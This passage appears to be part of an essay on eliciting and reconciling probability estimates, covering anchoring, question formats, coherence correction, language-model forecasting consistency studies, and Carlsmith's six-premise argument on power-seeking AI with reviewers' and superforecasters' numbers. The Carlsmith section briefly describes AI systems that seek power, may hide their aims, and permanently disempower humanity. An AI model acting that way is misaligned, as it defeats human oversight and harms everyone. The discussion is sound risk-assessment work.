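Multiplying many steps tends to lower the estimate, so a questionnaire's writer could get a figure below the direct estimate by listing steps or above it by listing routes. Adding an item for "any other route" to the chain would help, but the car experiment suggests that people would give it too low a probability.

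Unpacking also makes offsetting revisions harder to interpret. Suppose a forecaster splits one hazard into three, sees the sum rise from 5% to 7%, and trims the new items until the sum is 5% again. That could be anchoring or a sensible correction, since splitting a hazard doesn't make it more dangerous. To find out, someone would have to ask for both years' estimates using the same list.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

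The form of the answer can matter even when two questions are mathematically equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, people named either a value that they thought the truth had only a 10% chance of falling below, or one that it had only a 10% chance of exceeding. A second group saw the median answers and judged the odds that the truth was above or below each one. Odds of 9 to 1 would have matched the first group's answers, but the second group's median was 3 to 1, or 75% instead of 90%.

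Neither format gave accurate answers. Events that the first group treated as 10% likely happened 24% of the time, so that group was overconfident. The second group was too cautious, giving an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time.

Question format can make a far larger difference when the probabilities are small. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated the risk of human extinction and other disasters. According to Williams, who wrote about the results with the institute, it also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. They first answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" after seeing ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails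 (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Median estimate by 2100 | In percent | As "1 in X", with examples | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Ezra Karger, its research director, describes a further test in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The researchers removed the examples with the lowest probabilities, and several people chose the lowest one left. This suggests that the examples were at least part of the cause.

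Karger isn't sure how to interpret this. The people who picked the lowest number may have had no idea how small it was, or they may have meant only that the risk is very low, as if ticking "very unlikely" rather than giving a probability. People can use percentages the same way. Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI causes human extinction. Khan wanted to be optimistic and answered about 15%.

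The share of the risk that people attributed to AI changed much less between formats. When people answered in percentages, the median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes, and when they answered in the "1 in X" format, it was 50%. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what individuals think, and the difference between 40% and 50% may not be meaningful. But the public may have had a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other dangers while having almost no stable view of how large any of those dangers is.

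Results also sometimes differ between surveys that use percentages. *Public opinion about existential risk*, a study of 395 people in the United States, found a median of 5% for human extinction within 100 years, similar to the tournament's public survey. But Rethink Priorities (2024) reports an earlier survey of Americans in which the median for extinction from AI alone by 2100 was about 15%, more than seven times the 2% above, though the most common answer was about 1%.

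This doesn't show that 1 in 30 million is the better estimate, because the low examples could have pulled answers down as easily as percentages had kept them up. When Karger gave the interview, the institute hadn't tried the second version on experts or superforecasters. Both groups have more practice with probabilities and often have settled views, so the effect on them would probably be smaller. But even an effect a thousandth as large as the public's would change their estimates by a factor of 600 or more.

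Researchers could learn which question formats work best by asking people about small probabilities with known answers. Karger suggests rare causes of death, such as lightning or a falling fridge, and was involved in a large experiment on such methods. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers.

### Signs of anchoring on a total

The experiments suggest several ways to tell whether a forecaster whose total has not changed is anchoring on it or has revised the parts in ways that offset each other.

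| Sign of anchoring | How to test for it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting numbers lead to different totals | Show forecasters different random numbers before they judge the same evidence | Strong for general-knowledge questions; for AI risk, only indirect evidence from the public survey |
| The total moves more when forecasters can't see their old answer | Show the old answers to a random half of the panel | A prediction, with indirect support from the weaker anchoring after a week |
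| The offsetting change comes only after the forecaster has calculated the total | Record the components and reasons before showing the total | A prediction |
| The last component is usually the one that offsets the others | Ask for the components in random order | A prediction |

An experiment that tests anchoring by showing people different starting numbers has to use numbers that are obviously random. If researchers show a panel an estimate by a well-known scientist, the members may reasonably treat it as evidence, so moving towards it isn't necessarily a mistake. For the same reason, it is hard to say whether the tournament's experts anchored on the published estimates in their reading material.

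Suppose everyone on a panel answered about 5% last year. This year, those who can see their old answers have a median of 6%, and those who can't have a median of 9%. Unless the gap is due to chance, seeing the old answers made a difference. Researchers should compare the medians rather than count how many people changed their answers, because people who can't see their old answer will rarely repeat it exactly, even if their view is the same. Old answers can also remind forecasters of good reasons they had forgotten. To separate this effect from anchoring on the number, a third group could see last year's reasons without the numbers.

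Most participants in the Spanish experiment by Gomez and colleagues repeated their direct estimates, but they could probably remember their earlier answers, so that result doesn't replace this test.

A forecaster might raise the first two steps, see that the product is now 10%, and only then lower a later step because countermeasures have improved. This could be an attempt to get back to 5%, but a surprising product is also a legitimate reason to recheck the steps. It would be stronger evidence of bias if the forecaster rechecked carefully whenever the product differed from 5% and never when it matched. Researchers could look for this pattern by logging every change made before and after the total appears.

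The estimate for the last step in a chain can fall for good reasons when the earlier estimates rise, as in the composition effect described above. To test for this, researchers should vary only the order of the questions and keep each step's definition and conditions the same. If the probability that countermeasures fail drops wherever the question appears, the forecaster probably has a view about countermeasures. If the change appears in whichever step is asked last, the forecaster is probably adjusting that answer to reach a particular total.

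Suppose the forecaster in the opening example raises the second step to 50%, leaves the third at 25%, and answers the question about building capable AI last. To get back to an overall estimate of 5%, the forecaster would have to lower the probability of building capable AI from 50% to 40%, after a year in which AI advanced faster than expected.

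## Finding and repairing inconsistent estimates

When a headline estimate and its components are inconsistent, the rules of probability don't determine which number should change. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage observed that people give up the opinions they feel unsure of and keep the ones they feel sure of, but complained that nobody had made "sure" and "unsure" precise.

### Weighting each estimate by its reliability

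Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, tried to supply what Savage found missing. They compare the forecaster to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances don't quite fit together. The surveyor assumes that there is one true layout and looks for the one that best fits the measurements. They likewise treat a direct estimate and a recomposed one as two noisy readings of a single underlying belief. They average the two, weighting each in proportion to one divided by the square of its typical error, so an estimate with half the error gets four times the weight.

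In one of their examples, someone puts the chance of dying from cancer at 35%, but also gives a 40% chance of developing cancer and a 70% chance of dying from it in that case. Multiplying the last two gives 28%. If all three answers have the same typical error in percentage points, and the errors are independent, the 28% figure gets 61% of the weight and the reconciled estimate is 31%.

If the three answers had the same *proportional* error instead, the chain would get only a third of the weight, because multiplying shrinks errors in percentage points but compounds proportional ones. Lindley and colleagues suggest using log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, when probabilities are small:

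reconciled log-odds = w × direct log-odds + (1 − w) × recomposed log-odds

Here w is the weight on the direct estimate. Suppose a forecaster directly estimates a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe (odds of 1 to 9), but their probabilities for the steps multiply to 2% (odds of 1 to 49).

| Typical error of the direct estimate, compared with the recomposed one | Weight on the direct estimate | Reconciled estimate |
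|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 80% | 7.3% |
| The same | 50% | 4.5% |
| Twice as large | 20% | 2.8% |

Suppose another forecaster starts at 10%, sees that the steps multiply to 2%, and lowers the headline estimate until it feels plausible, stopping at 7.3%. This is anchoring, but it produces the same answer as a careful reconciliation that gives the old number 80% of the weight. The size of the change therefore can't distinguish anchoring from reconciliation. That depends on whether the forecaster had good reason, before seeing the 2%, to give the old number that much weight.

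A forecaster can check this by applying the same weight to a different result. If the steps had multiplied to 30% instead of 2%, an 80% weight on the direct estimate would give 12.7%. Someone who would move from 10% to 7.3% after the 2% result but stay at 10% after the 30% result is not using a fixed weight.

Finding the right weight is difficult. Lindley and colleagues asked one person for a range around each probability and took a wider range to mean a larger error. Another method is to ask the same questions again later and see how much the answers vary, as in the random-error model described earlier. But people remember their previous answers, so this method would give more weight to estimates affected by the anchoring it is supposed to detect. A forecaster anchored on 10% will repeat it every year, and the lack of variation will make the direct estimate look very reliable.

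The two estimates may also share errors, since the same person makes both from much the same evidence. In an example about an energy crisis, Lindley and colleagues combined a direct estimate of 70% with a recomposed one of 65%. When they assumed independent errors, the result was 67% and three times as precise as the original estimate. When they assumed moderately correlated errors, it was still 67% but only one and a half times as precise.

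Correlation between the two estimates' errors can also change how much weight each should get. If the recomposed estimate has twice the error of the direct one and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the recomposed estimate is zero. The forecaster would then be right to stay at 10%, but only with evidence for both the error ratio and the correlation.

Reconciling a forecaster's answers gives the best estimate of what the forecaster believes, which may differ from what somebody else should conclude. Lindley and colleagues imagine an expert who gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 30% chance of not happening. Reconciling the two answers gives a 65% chance that it happens. But an outsider who thinks the expert tends to be right, and too cautious, might conclude that the probability is 77%. For AI catastrophe, no forecaster has a record that could be used to calculate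 such an adjustment.

### The nearest coherent set

A simpler repair, *coherence correction*, replaces a set of answers with the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. Suppose someone assigns probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% to four possibilities, exactly one of which is true. These add up to 120%, so the correction subtracts five percentage points from each, giving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. In effect, this treats all four answers as equally reliable.

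"Nearest" depends on how one measures distance. For the earlier forecaster, whose headline estimate of 10% was twice the product of the three steps, one correction minimizes the squared changes in percentage points, and another minimizes the squared proportional changes.

| | Stated | Nearest in percentage points | Nearest in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 50% | 50.5% | 59.5% |
| Second step | 40% | 40.6% | 47.6% |
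| Third step | 25% | 26.0% | 29.7% |
| Headline | 10% | 5.3% | 8.4% |

Raising the third step by one percentage point raises the product by only 0.2 points, so lowering the headline closes the gap with a much smaller change. The first correction therefore moves the headline almost all the way to the product. The second correction multiplies each step by about 1.19 and divides the headline by the same factor. Neither correction uses any information about which of the forecaster's judgments are better.

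Coherence correction can still improve accuracy. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 British intelligence analysts a puzzle about a captive from a region with four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each. They judged how likely the captive was to belong to each tribe. The study compared their answers with a calculation using Bayes' theorem.

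The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 154% for analysts who used any method they liked and 177% for those trained in a structured technique that intelligence agencies recommend. When the analysts judged only whether the captive came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the totals were close to 100%, as expected from the research on unpacking. Correcting the four probabilities cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, a reduction of 35%. Averaging the corrected answers across analysts brought the reduction to 61%.

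But the same correction cut the average error of randomly generated answers from 33 points to 21, a 36% reduction. Most of the analysts' gain therefore probably came from removing the excess in their totals, which requires no knowledge of the tribes. Because the benchmark was a calculation, the experiment doesn't show how much correction would help with forecasts of real events.

Mandel and colleagues cite a 2013 study of general-knowledge questions, in which Karvetski, Olson, Mandel and Twardy found that coherence correction made answers more accurate, and that giving more weight to more coherent people improved the group's average further. Predd, Osherson and two colleagues had helped develop this approach in a 2008 paper. In the version used for the analysts, someone who gave each of the four tribes a 50% probability would get about 8% of the weight of a perfectly coherent person. That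 seems sensible, because people often answer 50% when they have no idea.

Correction doesn't change a forecast that consists only of a headline estimate, because the probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe usually add up to 100% already.

Repairing inconsistent estimates can also make a set of forecasts more accurate overall while making the one that matters less accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give the example of a forecaster who assigns a 40% chance to a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance to the candidate winning by at least 5%. These forecasts are inconsistent, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the right answers are 40% and 30%, this repair reduces the total squared error from 0.04 to 0.025, in line with the accuracy argument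 for coherence, but it moves the first forecast from the correct 40% to 45%.

### Consistency tests of language models

Researchers can check a forecaster's consistency without waiting to see what happens. For AI catastrophe, this may be the only check available, so it matters whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. Most of the recent evidence on this question comes from language models.

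In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models about logically related events in separate conversations to test whether their forecasts followed ten consistency rules. They measured each inconsistency by the profit that someone betting against the model could guarantee. They counted it as a violation if it was at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The table shows how often o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke five of the rules. It also shows the correlation between violations and Brier scores across the models tested. A positive correlation means that less consistent models forecast worse. The first figure in each cell is for questions from forecasting websites, and the second is for questions based on news articles.

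| Rule | Broken by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| An event is no likelier than anything it implies | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Chain rule with two steps | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Chain rule with three steps | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| Law of total probability | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

Consistency with the chain rule, which most models of AI catastrophe use, was the best guide to accuracy. But these correlations come from only a handful of forecasting models, and more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted one model's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profits. The model broke the targeted rules less often, but its accuracy didn't reliably improve. A model can also pass several of the tests by answering 50% to every question.

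Newer models break the simplest rules of probability less often. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models and found that they rated a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts in 0% to 10% of cases. They did worse when questions varied the strength of a cause, reversing the expected order of the probabilities in 28% to 33% of cases.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven recent models' direct estimates matched their decomposed ones, using puzzles with calculable answers. In one puzzle, a model read several news sources' reports on whether a factory would close, along with the sources' past records. It estimated the probability of closure directly. It also estimated the probability that one source was careful, and the probability of closure if that source was careful and if it was careless. The most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had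 average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between their direct and decomposed estimates.

Within every model, larger gaps between the decomposed and direct estimates went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this is automatic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap was a useful warning, but it didn't show which estimate to trust. Overall, the decomposed estimate was closer in only 39% to 49% of cases. Where the gap was large, it was closer 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Always trusting the decomposed estimate, or always trusting the direct one, would therefore have improved accuracy for some models and reduced it for others.

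Potash also reworded some questions to see which gaps persisted. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly appeared under some wordings and not others, while more of Gemini's persisted. Averaging repeated answers can remove gaps that vary with the wording, but not those that persist. Lindley and colleagues' method has the same limit because it assumes that the errors are noise around a single coherent belief.

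Language models may sometimes have such a belief. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) derived probabilities from models' internal representations of events, requiring the probabilities to obey rules such as addition. These probabilities were more coherent than the ones the models stated, and were close to the true ones.

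The best evidence on repairing forecasts of real events comes from Yuan and colleagues. They used GPT-5.1 with web search to forecast 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026, along with several related questions for each. The probabilities it gave to an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. They then compared several ways to repair the forecasts, including a smaller language model they had trained to revise each group of related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them.

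| Repair | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% |
| Trained model | −9.3% |
| Trained model, without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Trained model, without training for consistency | −9.7% |

The first two repairs removed every inconsistency the researchers tested for, but one improved the forecasts only slightly and the other made them worse. Most of the trained model's gain depended on reading the reasoning. Training it for consistency made its forecasts much more consistent but no more accurate.

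Training for accuracy can improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a model trained only on the outcomes of forecasts also became more consistent. So consistency may be more a by-product of good forecasting than a cause of it. A person with estimates of 10% and 2% would probably gain more from comparing the reasons for each than from averaging them.

### Reporting more than one number

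Another response to the disagreement is to report both numbers, or a range. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes up chance and ignorance. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls *belief*. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two measures your ignorance about the unseen sides.

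Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, and treating the rest as ignorance. Both of these experts would give a probability of 25%:

| | Support for catastrophe | Support for no catastrophe | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Second expert | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% |

Each row shows three times as much support for no catastrophe as for catastrophe, but the second describes an expert who knows almost nothing. An expert could move from the second row to the first over several years of research and answer "25%" throughout. An unchanged headline estimate can therefore hide a great deal of learning, even when nobody has adjusted a component to keep the estimate the same. Researchers can't recover the three figures from the headline estimate alone, so they would have to ask for them.

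Harford objects more broadly that even an accurate number may not help people decide what to do. He retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think enough about whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. He also points out that people make predictions for many other reasons, such as to start a conversation or attract attention. For AI, a regulator might find a list of ways things could go wrong more useful than another p(doom).

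But some decisions need a single number, or at least require people to act as if they had one. Suppose a government is considering a safety measure that is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is above some threshold. If the threshold is 1%, the forecaster with estimates of 2% and 10% can report the range, since the measure is worthwhile either way. If the threshold is 5%, the range doesn't settle the question, and refusing to choose a number means going without the measure by default.

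In that case, the answer depends on the weights. If the direct estimate gets 80% of the weight, the reconciled risk is 7.3%, which is high enough to make the measure worthwhile. With equal weights, the reconciled risk is only 4.5%, which is too low. A forecaster advising the government should therefore report both original estimates and the reasons for the weights, so officials can see that their decision depends on how much they trust the forecaster's direct judgment.

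## Multi-stage estimates of AI catastrophe

Few people who publish an overall estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe also publish its components and the reasons for each. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives both, and 33 reviewers and superforecasters later gave their own probabilities for its argument. Their answers let us compare forecasters' components with their totals.

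### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns one kind of catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith focuses on what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and have a reasonably accurate picture of what they would gain from power over people. He gives the probability that each of six premises will be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones are true.

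| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
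| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first number is his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on research at the funder he worked for. He gives the second premise 80% because planning and awareness would help with many tasks. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems do the same work without being APS systems.

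Carlsmith is least sure how to think about the third premise. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that wouldn't seek power in any situation, but developers only need a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot with that. But a system could hide its aims, or companies under competitive pressure could knowingly take the risk.

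If the third premise is true, dangerous systems that people want to use probably exist, and he expects the less responsible developers to use them. He gives the fourth premise only 65% because smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings. A trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far short of the disempowerment of humanity, so he gives the fifth premise only 40%. He admits that he hasn't thought much about the sixth.

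Carlsmith discusses the errors that Yudkowsky attributes to the multiple-stage fallacy and accepts that his method is vulnerable to them. Because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, he treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. But he points out that using very few premises can obscure how many things have to happen. He also has two more general doubts that favor a lower estimate. Detailed visions of the future tend to be wrong, and the people he talks to most about AI risk largely worry about it already.

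When he used low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Given that variation, repeating "5%" a year later would have meant little, and so would changing it to 4% or 7%.

As a check, he restated the argument in three premises: APS systems are feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). These multiply to 4.6%, which he also rounds to 5%. If the extra steps had lowered his estimate, removing half of them should have raised it. However, he already had the six numbers in mind and says he tried to make the versions consistent, so the second total isn't independent of the first. He doubts that the exercise did much to prevent bias.

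The two versions are also slightly inconsistent. The shorter one drops the requirement for strong incentives, so it covers every catastrophe in the longer one and possibly some others. Its total should therefore be at least as high as the longer version's 5.1%, but it is 4.6%. The difference is much smaller than the swings he attributes to his mood, but it shows how easily estimates can become incoherent even when someone is trying to keep them consistent.

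### A total that moved without its parts

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. He left the six original probabilities in place and used them again a year later when he compared his views with those of superforecasters. His total at least doubled while the published parts stayed fixed, which is the reverse of offsetting revisions.

The original numbers limit what could have changed. The table shows the total after various revisions, with the other premises left as they were.

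| Revision | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 becomes certain | 7.9% |
| Premises 1 and 2 both become certain | 9.9% |
| Premise 3 rises from 40% to 78% | 10% |
| Premise 5 rises from 40% to 78% | 10% |
| Premises 1 to 5 each rise by about a seventh | 10% |

So faster AI progress can't explain the revision by itself. Even if Carlsmith had become certain that people could build APS systems and would have strong incentives to do so, the total would still have been just under 10%. He must also have become more pessimistic about the other four premises, or about catastrophes that the six premises leave out.

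In a critical review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares thought that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic. He replied that he had been considering a change to the fifth premise, because worlds where AI does that much damage might be much more likely to end with everyone being killed, but he gave no new number.

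If the revision came from catastrophes outside the premises, all six probabilities could stay the same. Carlsmith told Soares that he doubted such cases made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%. But in the report he had allowed only a percentage point or two for them, so this would also have been a large change of mind.

His later essay on predictable updating suggests that he revised the overall estimate directly. It is reasonable to correct a total before working out which part was mistaken, since a direct judgment can be better than the components, and an author who waits for a full set of new component estimates may publish an outdated total for years. But he gave numbers in the report to help people disagree productively, and a reader who wants to dispute the 10% no longer knows which premise to argue about.

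### Reviewers who attacked the structure

Carlsmith's 12 reviewers gave totals ranging from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Thorstad's total is so low mainly because he gave the third premise a probability of 0.1% and the fifth a probability of 0.5%.

Soares gave the three premises of the shorter version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He said his real estimate was higher, partly because he hadn't fully corrected for the number of steps. To test this, he also filled in the six-premise version, quickly and to the nearest 5%, with 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The eight-point drop matches his prediction, but he made the prediction before he chose the numbers, so it could have influenced them. Rounding each step to the nearest 5% could also produce much of the drop.

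He also complains more broadly that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%. Six such steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%, and he found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. But Carlsmith didn't give each step a similar probability in both versions, since his geometric mean was 61% with six premises and 36% with three. The totals could be similar because Carlsmith had a settled view of the risk, or because he chose the second set of numbers to match the first.

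Carlsmith had also rephrased the argument as a list of ways humanity could survive. Soares objected that this keeps the same imbalance, since catastrophe still requires every step and survival requires only that one fail. He wanted an argument in which *survival* requires several things, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. Somebody trying to sound moderate might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

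Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that survival doesn't strictly need all three conditions. For instance, a mediocre research culture might solve an easy problem. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, its overall chance would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, rather than 22.5%.

He also argued that some events do require many separate things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. When several steps share a cause, he would make that cause a separate premise. For AI, he suggested three such causes: a sudden jump in capabilities, a generally incompetent response from society, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. He saw less reason to expect a link between how hard the technical problem is and when advanced AI arrives. Making shared causes explicit seems better than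 arguing over the right number of steps, because it gives the two sides something specific to estimate.

The forecaster Eli Lifland objected to the structure for a different reason. He thought that Carlsmith's premises lead people to picture particular systems causing a disaster, which makes it easy to forget how many companies and governments would have to behave safely. Taking them all into account, he thought, might justify very high probabilities for some premises. He compared the problem to a board game, in which players look for positions from which they will probably win. For AI, that would be a stable situation in which nobody is going to build a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith agreed that the number of actors matters but thought that a full analysis of good outcomes would cover too much, including misuse by humans and risks unrelated to AI.

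Lifland kept Carlsmith's 65% and 95% for the first and last premises, but raised the middle four to 90%, 75%, 90% and 80%. His total was 30%, almost six times Carlsmith's. None of the four more than doubled, so the large gap between the totals came from several moderate differences on individual premises. He also gave 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, but that includes scenarios the six premises don't cover, so it isn't a direct estimate of the same event.

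Nine of the reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises and for the total. For eight of them, the total was roughly the product of the premise probabilities. The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, whose premise probabilities multiply to 44% but whose total was 65%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy too, so he probably left the gap deliberately. The other eight may have simply multiplied their premise probabilities to get the total, in which case the match isn't evidence of what they would have answered directly.

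### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy, the funder Carlsmith worked for, supported a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for superforecasters to review the report. Twenty-one of them, ten classed as AI experts, answered separately in September 2022. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could update their forecasts in May 2023. The table shows the median answers in both rounds.

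| | Carlsmith, 2021 | September 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
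| Stated total | About 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

In 2023 the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the last three. Their medians for the first three multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They seem to have expected powerful AI that is hard to make safe, but to have trusted people to contain the damage. The same pattern would appear if they had started with a low total in mind and lowered their estimates for the later premises to reach it, and the medians don't show which explanation is right.

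The change between the two rounds is stranger, because the product of the medians fell by more than three quarters while the median total more than tripled. Such a shift in one person's estimates would need an explanation, but these are medians of a group whose membership changed. As with the three-person panel near the start, the median total need not follow the median components.

In that panel, the product of the medians was higher than the median total, but in other panels it can be lower. Suppose three people estimate the chance that an AI system causes serious damage and the chance that it then disempowers humanity.

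| | Serious damage | Disempowerment, given damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Second person | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Third person | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The median total is 9%, but multiplying the median components gives 1%, which matches only the third person's estimate. The first two people each doubt only one step, and they doubt different steps. Taking the median of each column loses this information.

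The superforecasters' answers show how large this effect can be. In the first round, 17 of the 21 gave a single definite number for every premise and for the total. Multiplying their median answers for the six premises gives 1.2%. Multiplying each person's six answers and then taking the median of the 17 products gives 0.2%. The two results differ by a factor of five, even though both calculations use the same answers and neither uses anyone's stated total.

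The gap in May 2023, between 0.2% and 1%, is also about a factor of five, but in the opposite direction. Taking medians could therefore explain all of it. The gap could also come from forecasters who raised their totals above their own products because they distrusted long chains, or from a mixture of the two. Each forecaster's answers from that round would be needed to find out.

The medians allow one limited test of coherence. A coherent person's total can't exceed any of their component estimates, so if everyone in a group is coherent, the group's median total can't exceed its median for any component. The superforecasters pass, because their median total of 1% is below their lowest component median, 5%. A median total of 8% would have proved that at least one of them was incoherent.

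### Totals that differ from the product

Good Judgment's survey included a question about the multiple-stage fallacy. It asked whether the product of a forecaster's answers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and if so, in which direction. A comparison of each person's stated total with their product gives a partial answer. For 13 of the 17 forecasters with complete numbers, the two closely match. The other four are:

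| Forecaster | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Of the four totals that differ from the product, three are higher, as Soares would expect, and one is lower. Four cases are too few to establish a tendency. The 13 matches aren't evidence against him either, because most of those totals were probably calculated by multiplying the stage estimates rather than judged directly. One forecaster's total, for example, was 0.000002%, which is too small to be an intuitive estimate.

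The two forecasters with the largest gaps may simply have overlooked the instruction to assume the earlier premises, rather than distrusted multiplication. AI expert 4 gave the last three premises 7%, 5% and 6%, and the total 5%, which look like four estimates of roughly the same overall risk. If so, multiplying the premise estimates would count the same doubts several times. AI expert 9 gave the sixth premise 10% but the total 15%. The total can't exceed 10% if the estimate for the sixth premise is conditional on all the earlier ones.

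Misreadings like these would also affect the panel's medians, because they lead forecasters to give very low probabilities for the later premises. A survey could catch them by showing each forecaster the running product after every step and asking whether they accept, for example, the implied chance that AI causes a trillion dollars of damage. Forecasters who see the product can adjust their answers to reach the total they want, so the survey would have to record their direct estimates and first answers before showing it.

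Good Judgment also asked a question with far fewer steps. It asked how likely humanity is, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, to go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 because people lost control of AGI. The median answer in May 2023 was 6%. By comparison, dividing the 1% total by the 80% chance that APS systems are feasible gives a risk of about 1.3% by 2070 if they are feasible.

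The superforecasters' estimate is almost five times as high when the question has one step instead of six. But the one-step question also allows 130 more years for the catastrophe to happen, and a risk that builds up slowly after AGI arrives would fall mostly in those years. It is also about AGI rather than APS systems. The panel gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070, half its figure for APS systems. Carlsmith noted that the two figures are compatible because the definitions differ, though he wasn't sure that the definitions justified so large a gap.

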